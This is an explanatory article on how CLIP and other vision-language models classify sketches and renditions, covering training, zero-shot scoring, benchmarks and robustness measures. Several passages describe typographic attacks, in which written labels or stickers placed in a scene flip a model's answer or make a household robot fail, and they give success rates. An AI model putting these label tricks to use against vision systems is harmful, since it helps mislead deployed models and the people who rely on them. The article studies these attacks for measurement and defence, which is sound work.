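# How Vision-Language Models Classify Sketches, Abstract Images and Images with Written Labels

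## How these models classify an image, and how a change of input is scored

Image classification is the task of naming what a picture shows, usually by choosing from a list of classes. For years researchers trained classifiers on photographs that people had sorted by hand, especially those in ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Such a classifier has one output for each class, so it cannot give any other answer. Vision-language models learn from images together with text, and they can compare any picture with any phrase. They recognise sketches, cartoons and other drawings far better than the older classifiers do. Writing in the picture also affects their answers. For example, a word on a note beside an object can help a model name the object or lead it to answer with the word instead.

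### Contrastive training

The best-known vision-language model is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that came with it. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and took at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each. The captions served as loose labels in place of classes assigned by people.

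CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. It then maps both vectors into a shared space and scales them to length 1. The resulting vectors are the embeddings of the image and the text. Their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

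Training proceeds in batches. Take N images and their N captions. The encoders produce N embeddings of each kind, and comparing every image with every caption gives a table of N × N cosines. N of these belong to true pairs. The other N² − N belong to images matched with some other image's caption. For image number i, the training program then computes a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

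lossᵢ = −log( exp(s · cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s · cᵢⱼ) )

Here cᵢⱼ is the cosine between image i and caption j, and s is a learned scale factor. The fraction is a softmax, which turns a row of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The loss is small when the true caption has a share close to 1. The program also calculates the loss for each caption across all the images and averages the two losses. It then adjusts both encoders slightly to lower this average, which raises the cosines of true pairs relative to those of false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch yields more than a billion cosines. They capped s at 100 because training became unstable above that.

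"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, describes an earlier model trained to write each image's caption. This model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words a caption contained, regardless of order. Training the simpler model to match images with captions, instead of predicting the words, made learning another four times more efficient.

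Any feature that helps the model pick out the right caption lowers the loss, whether it is the shape of the object, the style of the picture or the lettering on a shop sign. The formula does not require the model to identify the main object.

### Zero-shot classification

A trained contrastive model can choose among classes for which it never had labelled examples. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a {class}" and runs the sentences through the text encoder. The model compares the image with each of them. If cₖ is the cosine between the image and the sentence for class k, the probability of that class is

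p(k) = exp(s · cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(s · cⱼ)

This is the training formula with class sentences in place of captions. The class with the highest cosine wins.

Suppose a photograph shows a clock, the list has only two classes, and s is 100. Then someone puts a note reading "taxi" beside the clock and takes the photograph again. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Cosine with "clock" | Cosine with "taxi" | Probability of "clock" | Probability of "taxi" |
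|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 0.28 | 0.25 | 95% | 5% |
| With the note | 0.26 | 0.29 | 5% | 95% |

In the top row the cosines differ by 0.03. Multiplying by 100 gives 3, and e³ is about 20, so the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the clock, a probability of about 95%. The note moves one cosine by 0.02 and the other by 0.04, which reverses the odds. These changes are tiny on a scale from −1 to 1, so a probability of 95% does not mean that the model is far from a mistake.

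The clock and taxi example comes from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a collection of photographs for testing such notes. In its illustration, a model gives "taxi" 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. With a scale of 100, a gap of about 0.02 between the two cosines would be enough to produce these percentages.

The outcome also depends on the list of classes. If "taxi" is not on the list, the model cannot output "taxi", though the note might still raise the share of a related class such as "car". The shares always add up to 1, so some class gets the largest share even when none of them fits.

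The wording of the text also affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for the bird and the machine called "crane". Captions on the internet are also rarely single words. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 different sentences added another 3.5. Westerhoff and colleagues average in the same way, and some of their sentences describe things other than photographs, such as "a drawing of a {}" and "a sculpture of a {}".

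### Models that write their answers

A contrastive model can only score the texts it is given, whereas a generative vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Developers usually build generative models by joining an existing image encoder to an existing language model.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, did this with LLaVA, an openly available model. They took CLIP's image encoder and, in place of the single embedding that CLIP compares with text, used its grid of vectors for the different parts of the picture. A matrix W converts each vector into one of the size that the language model uses for words:

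H = W · Z

Z stands for the encoder's output and H for the converted vectors. The language model receives H alongside the question, as if it were extra words, and produces its answer piece by piece. Liu and colleagues trained the system in two stages, keeping the image encoder fixed in both. They first adjusted only W, using 595,000 captioned images, so that the language model could use the converted vectors without being changed itself. Then they adjusted W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions with responses.

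*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents LLaVA as a minimal template in which a shallow connection joins a strong frozen encoder to a capable language model. The language model in such a design receives the picture only through the encoder, so it must rely on the encoder's vectors even if they represent a printed word strongly and the object weakly. But it does not compare cosine similarities and may weigh the same information differently, so one cannot infer a generative model's behaviour from that of the CLIP encoder inside it.

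A generative model can write anything, so the user needs a way to get a class name from it. The user can let the model name the object freely and have a program find the nearest class name, put the whole list of classes in the question, or offer a few options. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tried all three methods on ImageNet in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, and the scores depended heavily on the method. On one set of 625 images, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.62% when it chose from four labels and the wrong ones were drawn at random. It scored 90.66% when the wrong labels were classes that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.69% when the question listed all 1,000 class names.

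When the list of names is long, models sometimes answer with a name that isn't on it. GPT-4o did so for about 5% of images and LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of LLaVA, for about 27%. LLaVA-OneVision scores 43.4% if every such answer counts as wrong, and 52.7% if a program replaces each one with the closest name on the list.

Westerhoff and colleagues ask what the image depicts, offer only two answers, "(a) clock" and "(b) taxi", and tell the model to reply with the letter only. This tests whether the writing or the object determines the answer, but it is a weak test of how well a model names objects in general. Most models should be able to tell a clock from a taxi when there is no note in the image, so a score near 100% on the unmarked photographs is unremarkable.

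### Unusual inputs and misleading inputs

Developers mostly test classifiers on images similar to those in the training data. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that is rare or absent in that data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US standards agency NIST, defines it more narrowly as data collected at a different time and perhaps under different conditions. Neither definition requires an adversary. For example, a charcoal sketch of a banana is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on photographs, even if the artist didn't intend to fool it.

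An adversarial input is one that has been altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. In the classic examples, the attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A typographic attack instead places readable, misleading text in the image, such as a note on a clock, which a person can read while still recognizing the clock.

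In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if researchers made them by altering existing images. This differs from the distinction between unusual and adversarial inputs. A photograph of a real note beside a clock is unmodified, even if the photographer put the note there to mislead. If software adds the same word to a photograph, the image is synthetic. Westerhoff and colleagues tested both versions.

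The same handwritten label can be either unusual or adversarial, depending on why someone put it there. Suppose a note reading "taxi" hangs next to the clock in a hotel lobby, with an arrow to the telephone. A photograph of it is an unusual input if nobody meant to deceive a camera. The input would be adversarial if someone had put up the same note in the same place to trick a robot, even though every pixel of the photograph would be the same.

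The hotel would want to know a model's average accuracy on the notes that people really write, but that average is too optimistic when an attacker can choose the word, its size and its position. A fixed collection of notes includes only some of these choices, so a model's accuracy on it is likely to overstate its accuracy against an attacker who searches for the worst one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of this problem, in which researchers published defences after testing them on weak attacks and stronger attacks later broke them.

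### Accuracy, drops and success rates

Accuracy is the share of images for which a model gives the right answer, so it depends on who decides which answers are right. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel the test images for 625 ImageNet classes and allowed several labels where an image showed several things. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed close to 90%. Relabeling alone cut the gap between the two models from nearly 14 points to under 8.

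The drop is accuracy on ordinary images minus accuracy on altered or unusual ones, in percentage points. A fall from 50% to 40% is a drop of 10 points, although the model has lost a fifth of its correct answers. Drops are most informative when the two sets of images differ only in the feature being tested. Westerhoff and colleagues took 1,162 photographs of objects with handwritten notes, then made a second version of each by covering the writing with the colour of the note. The object, the lighting and the note stay the same, so a difference in accuracy comes from the writing. One of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 99.22% with the writing covered and 33.85% with it visible, a drop of about 65 points.

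The attack success rate is how often an attack produces the result the attacker wants. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) uses the targeted version, in which an attack succeeds if the predicted class changes to the one named by the text written on the image. Its test set consists of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, each with the name of a randomly chosen wrong class written on it.

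With only two options, every error is an answer for the attack word, but a longer list allows other wrong answers. In another invented example, a model classifies 100 photographs and gets 90 right without misleading text. With the text, it gets 50 right, answers with the attack word 45 times and gives some other wrong answer 5 times. Accuracy under attack is 50%, the drop is 40 percentage points and the success rate is 45%. Some researchers would count only the 90 photographs that the model got right without the text. If 42 of the 45 successes are among them, the success rate becomes 42 out of 90, or 47%.

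The choice of denominator hardly matters here, but in other cases it can matter a great deal. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers bearing the name of the goal object in simulated homes, where a robot had to find and move that object. They report that the stickers succeeded in making the robot fail in 67.8% of attempts (40 of 59). The full set had 1,199 attempts, but the robot failed at most of them without any sticker, so they kept only those in which a failure could be attributed to the sticker. This restriction is sensible, but it means that 67.8% is not the chance that a sticker spoils an arbitrary attempt, and the figure should not be compared with a drop of 65 points.

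### Effective robustness

Models can be compared by how much their accuracy drops on a new test set, including one of sketches or other unusual images. For example, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports results on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet's. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points on it, while CLIP models lose about 6.

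Models also differ in ordinary accuracy, which makes their robustness hard to compare. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second does better on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. To judge which is more robust, one needs to know how good each shifted score is for a model with that starting accuracy.

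They found the yardstick by testing 204 models. Among ordinary classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on several sets of shifted images very closely: a better classifier does better on both, along a regular curve. Effective robustness is the distance of a model above that curve:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

For a model f, acc₁ is accuracy on ordinary images and acc₂ is accuracy on shifted ones. The function β gives the acc₂ expected of an ordinary classifier with the same acc₁. Taori and colleagues find β by converting each accuracy x to its log-odds, log(x / (1 − x)), and fitting a straight line to the 78 models that had no special training for robustness.

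Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line for sketches gives a classifier's expected log-odds as its log-odds on photographs minus 2, which is the same as dividing its odds by about 7.4. A classifier with 76% accuracy on photographs has odds of 3.17 to 1. Dividing gives 0.43 to 1, or an expected accuracy of 30% on sketches. A classifier with 90% on photographs has an expected 55%. If both score 50% on sketches, the first has an effective robustness of +20 points and the second has −5 points.

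A model's effective robustness can rise because the model has become worse at photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy after a model is modified. In their results, models trained to resist small adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. However, this training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points in the models they could compare before and after.

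The curve comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet, for which sketches are unusual. A model far above the curve does better on sketches than those classifiers would at the same ordinary accuracy, but it does not necessarily cope well with unfamiliar kinds of image. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures from the internet, which may include a great many drawings. If so, sketches are not out-of-distribution for CLIP.

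## 2018 to January 2021: from failure on sketches to CLIP

In 2018 the leading image classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over a picture and combine their outputs through many layers. CNNs did badly on line drawings. This conflicted with the usual explanation of how they work, which is that early layers find edges, middle layers assemble the edges into parts such as wheels or ears, and late layers recognise whole objects. If that were right, CNNs should do well on line drawings, which keep the edges and drop almost everything else.

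### Shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed instead that CNNs identify objects mainly by texture, while people go by contours. They used "texture" to mean a surface pattern that looks much the same throughout, such as fur, elephant skin or a wall of bottles.

They first made grey versions, solid black silhouettes and thin edge drawings from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. People and networks named nearly all the originals and grey versions correctly. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on the edge drawings.

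This fits the texture explanation, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that it also fits a simpler one. The networks had trained only on natural photographs, so they might fail on edge drawings because they had never seen any. To separate the two explanations, the researchers needed images that look fairly natural but combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

They made 1,280 such images in 16 everyday categories using style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture using the local patterns of another. For example, they combined a photograph of a cat with a photograph of elephant skin to produce a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only photographs that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so if a network classified the result as an elephant, the reason could not be that it was unable to recognise the cat in the original photograph.

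Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers translated ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the same 16 categories. They then set aside every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture and calculated

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape share |
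|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The four networks are well-known CNNs, and the number in a name such as ResNet-50 is the number of layers. The shape share excludes answers that match neither category, so a network could have a high shape share and still recognise few of the objects. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

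Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the preference came from the training pictures. ImageNet may not require a network to learn shapes. They cite BagNets, a family of networks that process small patches of a picture separately and cannot learn how distant parts fit together. A BagNet using patches of 9 × 9 pixels has the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs.

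To remove this shortcut, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the class. Trained and tested on the new collection, Stylized-ImageNet, the same kind of BagNet included the correct class in its five guesses only 10.0% of the time, while an ordinary ResNet-50 did so 79.0% of the time. This ResNet-50 had a shape share of 81%, against 22% for one trained on the original photographs. Both had the same design, so the preference for texture is not built into it.

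The shape-based network, trained on stylised images, had the correct label among its five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs. The standard network, trained on photographs, did so for 16.4% of stylised images. With a single guess, the shape-based network correctly named 60.2% of ImageNet's photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both collections and then on photographs alone removed this loss, giving an accuracy of 76.7%.

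### A re-examination in 2025

The conflict test became a standard way to compare networks with people. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in it. First, the "texture" that style transfer copies also includes colour and pieces of contour, so a network that answers "chair" for a boat in a chair pattern may have recognised parts of a chair's shape. Second, the texture covers the whole picture while the shape occupies only part of it, so a CNN, which adds up evidence from all positions, receives more evidence for the texture. Third, the icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape.

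Burgert and colleagues also object to forcing a network to choose between cues, because it may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without depending on that cue in normal pictures. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges. To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories, and this time the people chose from written class names.

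The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| DeiT, a transformer | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
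| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Transformers, the other main design for image encoders, let every part of a picture exchange information with every other part. The basic ResNet-50, a CNN, kept about 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but 28% when the parts were broken into pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

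The comparison between shape and texture is less clear than these figures suggest, because the treatments were not equally strong. In the researchers' measurements, made at almost the same settings, the 6 × 6 shuffle preserved about 18% of a picture's shape information, while the smoothing preserved about 52% of its texture. A network that depended equally on both would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters weaken a cue without removing it, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between tiles. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable because both saw the same altered pictures. With the 6 × 6 shuffle, people lost about a quarter of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters.

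So these CNNs probably do not rely mainly on texture in the strict sense. There is much stronger evidence that they depend on small-scale detail more than people do. Tests on smoothed or shuffled photographs do not show how this affects their performance on drawings, because such photographs are still very different from sketches.

### ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R

Researchers needed large collections of drawings to measure the problem. ImageNet has few, because its makers asked annotators for "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch to match ImageNet's validation set, with 50,000 images, 50 for each of the same 1,000 classes. For each class, they ran a black-and-white Google Images search for "sketch of" followed by the class name and took 100 results.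 They then manually deleted pictures that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so some classes have fewer than 50 distinct drawings.

Wang and colleagues tested AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, and it named 12.0% of the sketches correctly, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Some of its mistakes seem to come from attending to a detail. It called a stethoscope a hook, a tricycle a safety pin and an Afghan hound a mop. It may have confused the hound with a mop because fur and mop strands have a similar texture. The other two mistakes look more like confusions of local shape, as Burgert and colleagues would expect. But Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the benefits of their own training method, so the examples are weak evidence of how common each kind of mistake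 is. Their method, which penalised the network for relying on small patches, raised accuracy by only one point.

ImageNet-R (R for renditions) covers fewer classes and many more styles. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from the photo site Flickr. They searched for class names with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Paid annotators selected the pictures that showed the object, and graduate students checked the selections. The researchers chose classes that people often depict, such as strawberries rather than radiators. They also avoided making annotators distinguish between very similar classes, such as drawings of Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

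The two collections overlap because Hendrycks and colleagues included the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch that matched their classes, after removing mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class. A model that does well on one collection will therefore tend to do well on the other, so the two results are not fully independent evidence.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* reports that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classifies 76.1% of ImageNet's photographs and 22.2% of the sketches. A fair comparison for ImageNet-R uses photographs of the same 200 classes, because these are easier to tell apart than all 1,000. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ResNet-50 correctly classifies 92.1% of these photographs and 36.1% of the renditions, a drop of 56 points. Comparing with the usual figure of 76.1% would make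 the drop look like 40 points.

They also tried several remedies, and the table gives accuracy on the same 200 classes after each.

| | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| With about 10 times more labelled training images | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| With training pictures repainted in artistic styles | 91.1% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 93.2% | 41.3% |
| With two other methods of distorting training pictures | 92.0% | 46.8% |

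Geirhos and colleagues had repainted their training pictures in a similar way, which raised their network's shape share by almost 60 points, but here repainting raised accuracy on renditions by 5.4 points. Gains on sketches were similar. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports 17.6% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch for an AlexNet trained with Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 10.3% and 12.0% for two ordinary versions. Passing the training pictures through random filters worked about as well, at 18.1%, and changes their textures without using any paintings.

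These gains partly support the texture explanation, since making textures unreliable during training helped. But most of the drop remained, even for a network that Stylized-ImageNet had trained to rely more on shape. If a preference for texture were the main reason for the failure, the improvement would probably have been larger. A network can learn to ignore surface patterns in photographs without learning how people draw a banana with six lines.

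Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a network first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures with hashtags did better on renditions, a result that later mattered for CLIP. They did not count the improvement as evidence that more pictures of the same kind would help, because Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet excludes them.

### CLIP against a ResNet of equal accuracy

OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021. Radford and colleagues compared their best version, a large transformer, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. They chose ResNet-101 because both models scored 76.2% on ImageNet's photographs, although CLIP did so zero-shot, without training on those examples.

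| Test set | What it contains | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs from the original collection | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions and settings | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
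| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled an earlier network | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

Because the two models have the same ordinary accuracy, the last column is roughly CLIP's effective robustness on each set. On sketches, ResNet-101 scores 51 points below its ImageNet score, and CLIP scores 16 points below its own. Radford and colleagues also tested two sets of video frames. In its announcement, *CLIP*, OpenAI says that the model narrows the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

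The largest difference in the table, on ImageNet-A, is also the least fair comparison. The dataset consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong, so any similar network is bound to do terribly on them. The standard ResNet-50 scores 0.8% on the set in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R have no such built-in disadvantage for ResNets, so they are better measures of how much CLIP had improved. ObjectNet consists of ordinary photographs, so CLIP's advantage of nearly 40 points there cannot come from skill with drawings.

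CLIP's best version was also a much larger model than ResNet-101 and a different type of network, and a sceptic could suspect that these differences explain its success. The smaller CLIP models make this unlikely. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness* compares pairs of models with nearly the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other as a CLIP model:

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
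|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9% | 60.5% | 35.5% |
| ResNet-101, standard | 76.2% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ResNet-101, CLIP | 62.3% | 68.0% | 41.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer), standard | 84.2% | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% |

In each pair, CLIP is clearly worse on photographs and clearly better on drawings and other renditions. CLIP's ResNet-50, the smallest model, is 16 points behind on ImageNet but 13 points ahead on sketches. Size and design also affect accuracy on sketches, where the standard transformer beats the two standard ResNets by about 13 and 16 points, but they cannot explain the differences within the pairs.

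On ImageNetV2, however, these smaller CLIP models score lower than their standard counterparts. Their accuracy drops only a little, but it was already much lower on ImageNet. The standard models would therefore have been better for classifying ordinary photographs in ImageNet's classes.

### Wording and averaging

Better wording and averaging over 80 sentences together raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by nearly 5 points. Radford and colleagues found a similar average gain across 36 datasets. They compare this gain to the benefit of using four times as much computing power, although changing the sentences requires no further training.

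The sentence can also clarify an ambiguous class name. In a collection of pet photographs, adding "a type of pet" shows that "boxer" means a breed of dog and not an athlete. The researchers found that naming the kind of picture also helped, as in "a satellite photo of a {label}." for satellite images. OpenAI warned that finding good wording sometimes takes trial and error.

Later measurements suggest that the wording of CLIP's text prompts may matter more for drawings than for photographs. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested CLIP's ViT-B/16 and got 66.7% on ImageNet, 74.0% on ImageNet-R and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. The ImageNet score is almost the same as in the table above, but the ImageNet-R score is 3.8 points lower and the ImageNet-Sketch score is 2.4 points lower. Huang and colleagues describe a single sentence template for each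 class, while the earlier scores average 80 sentences. Varied sentences may suit varied pictures better than one sentence about a photo, though other differences between the two tests could also be responsible. CLIP still scores far higher than the standard ResNets on drawings.

### Fitting CLIP to ImageNet

ResNet-101 was trained on ImageNet and CLIP was not, which may explain the difference. OpenAI conjectured that ordinary classifiers "cheat" on the benchmark by learning whatever works on ImageNet, including coincidental patterns that hold only in that dataset. CLIP could not do this because it had never trained on ImageNet's labels.

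Radford and colleagues tested the idea by letting CLIP study. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. If z is the vector that the encoder produces for a picture, the classifier gives class k the score

scoreₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ

where wₖ is a list of learned weights and bₖ a learned number. In zero-shot classification the text embedding of the class name does the job of wₖ. The only change is therefore the set of vectors with which the model compares each picture. The encoder processes a sketch exactly as before.

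Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the whole field had gained in the previous three years. But average accuracy over the seven shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy dropped by 2.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 4.7 on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 1.9 on ImageNet-A, and it barely changed on the two video sets. Only ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, showed a clear improvement.

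Part of this supports the conjecture. The classifier evidently learned things that help with ImageNet's photographs and with little else, perhaps typical backgrounds or the habits of the people who assigned the labels. Radford and colleagues could not say with confidence whether such coincidences explained the gain, or whether retraining the whole model instead of just the last step would have the same effect.

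But the same result limits how much the conjecture can explain. CLIP led ResNet-101 on sketches by 35 points, and fitting CLIP to ImageNet reduced that lead by only 2.8 points. The fitted model still named 57.4% of the sketches correctly, while the standard ViT-B/16, which is almost as good on photographs at 84.2%, named 38.1%. If fitting a model to ImageNet's labels were enough to ruin its recognition of drawings, CLIP should have lost far more.

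A defender of the conjecture could reply that CLIP was barely fitted to ImageNet. ResNet-101 learned all its features from ImageNet, whereas CLIP kept an encoder trained on data from the internet and adjusted only the final comparison. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it concedes the main point, that CLIP's ability to recognise sketches lies mostly in its encoder. That leaves the question of how the encoder came to be different.

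Radford and colleagues also trained the classifier on only a few labelled photographs per class. These versions had more effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet models but less than zero-shot CLIP, so even a little training lost some robustness. With 16 photographs per class, or 16,000 in total, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust on the shifted sets. For classifying drawings, using the class names worked better than training on those photographs.

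### Handwritten digits

MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, has been one of the easiest tests in machine learning for decades. Zero-shot CLIP classified 88% of the images correctly, while OpenAI gives the human score as 99.75%. Radford and colleagues note that CLIP does worse than even logistic regression on the raw pixels, a very simple method that learns one weight per pixel for each digit.

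The result seems odd because a digit is far simpler than a sketch of a guitar. To explain it, Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's 400 million training images for pictures that resembled MNIST's digits, both in meaning and as near-duplicates, and found almost none. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation and instead relies on its training data being so varied that nearly every test image resembles something in it. They call this a naive assumption that is easy to violate, as happened with MNIST.

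CLIP had learned to read text in images, which OpenAI lists among the skills that standard ImageNet models lack. In one test, the researchers turned sentences from film reviews into pictures of text and trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier did as well as a simple language model that received the words directly. An encoder can therefore represent the meaning of printed sentences even if it misreads handwritten digits.

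If CLIP's results on sketches reflected a general ability to recognise objects from bare lines, one would expect it to manage ten handwritten digits. Its failure suggests that it does well on the kinds of pictures its training data contained, and the internet has many more drawings of animals and tools than scans of single handwritten digits. Later researchers tested this explanation for sketches directly by checking and changing the training data. Radford and colleagues' search for digits in the training data was an early, small version of such a test, but one failure on missing data does not prove that all of CLIP's successes depended on similar training images.

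### What the comparison showed about language

The original experiments are compatible with the idea that learning from language made CLIP robust, but they do not establish it. The word "banana" can appear in captions for a photograph, a cartoon and a plush toy, so a model that learns from captions might learn what these pictures have in common.

They do show one practical benefit of language. Some of the shifted test sets use classes that are broader than ImageNet's or slightly different. With an ordinary classifier, the researcher has to translate ImageNet's classes into the new test's categories, but with CLIP the researcher can write the new class names directly. This raised average effective robustness by about 5 points, mostly because of large gains on the two video sets. On ObjectNet the gain was 2.3 points. These gains come from using language when the model classifies, so they do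 not show whether captions produced a better image encoder during training.

The comparison with ResNet-101 changes too many things at once to show what made CLIP's encoder more robust. CLIP trained on captions instead of labels, 400 million images instead of 1.28 million, and pictures from across the internet instead of photographs chosen to exclude drawings. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that either the large, diverse training set or the use of language could have made CLIP more robust, whether or not it is later fitted to ImageNet.

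More recent evidence has the same problem. Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP was closer to people than any other model under all but one of the alterations, and they suggest that training on images with text encourages more human-like vision. But DeiT, a transformer that learns from labelled images without captions, kept 73.0% of its accuracy in the 6 × 6 shuffle, against 75.8% for CLIP and 76.3% for people. The basic ResNet-50 kept 27.6%, so most of the improvement over it was evidently possible without captions. The remaining difference between DeiT and CLIP is small, and the two models also trained on different pictures.

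Radford and colleagues did not isolate the effect of language. Doing so would have required training two models on the same images, one with the captions and one with another kind of supervision, and testing both on drawings.

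## March 2021: a written label overrides the object

In March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, Goh, Olah and colleagues at the company published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of what individual units in CLIP's image encoder respond to. They found that some units respond to the same thing whether it is photographed, drawn or written as a word. This might explain why CLIP recognises drawings so well. It also lets people change the model's answer with a handwritten label.

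### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

Researchers call these units neurons. For each image, a neuron produces a number, its activation, and it "fires" when that number is high. Goh and colleagues mainly studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in a mid-sized CLIP model, an enlarged ResNet-50. This layer has thousands of neurons. To find out what a neuron responds to, they searched a large collection for the images that activated it most. They also used a program to generate images that would activate it strongly, and they turned English words into pictures to see which words made it fire.

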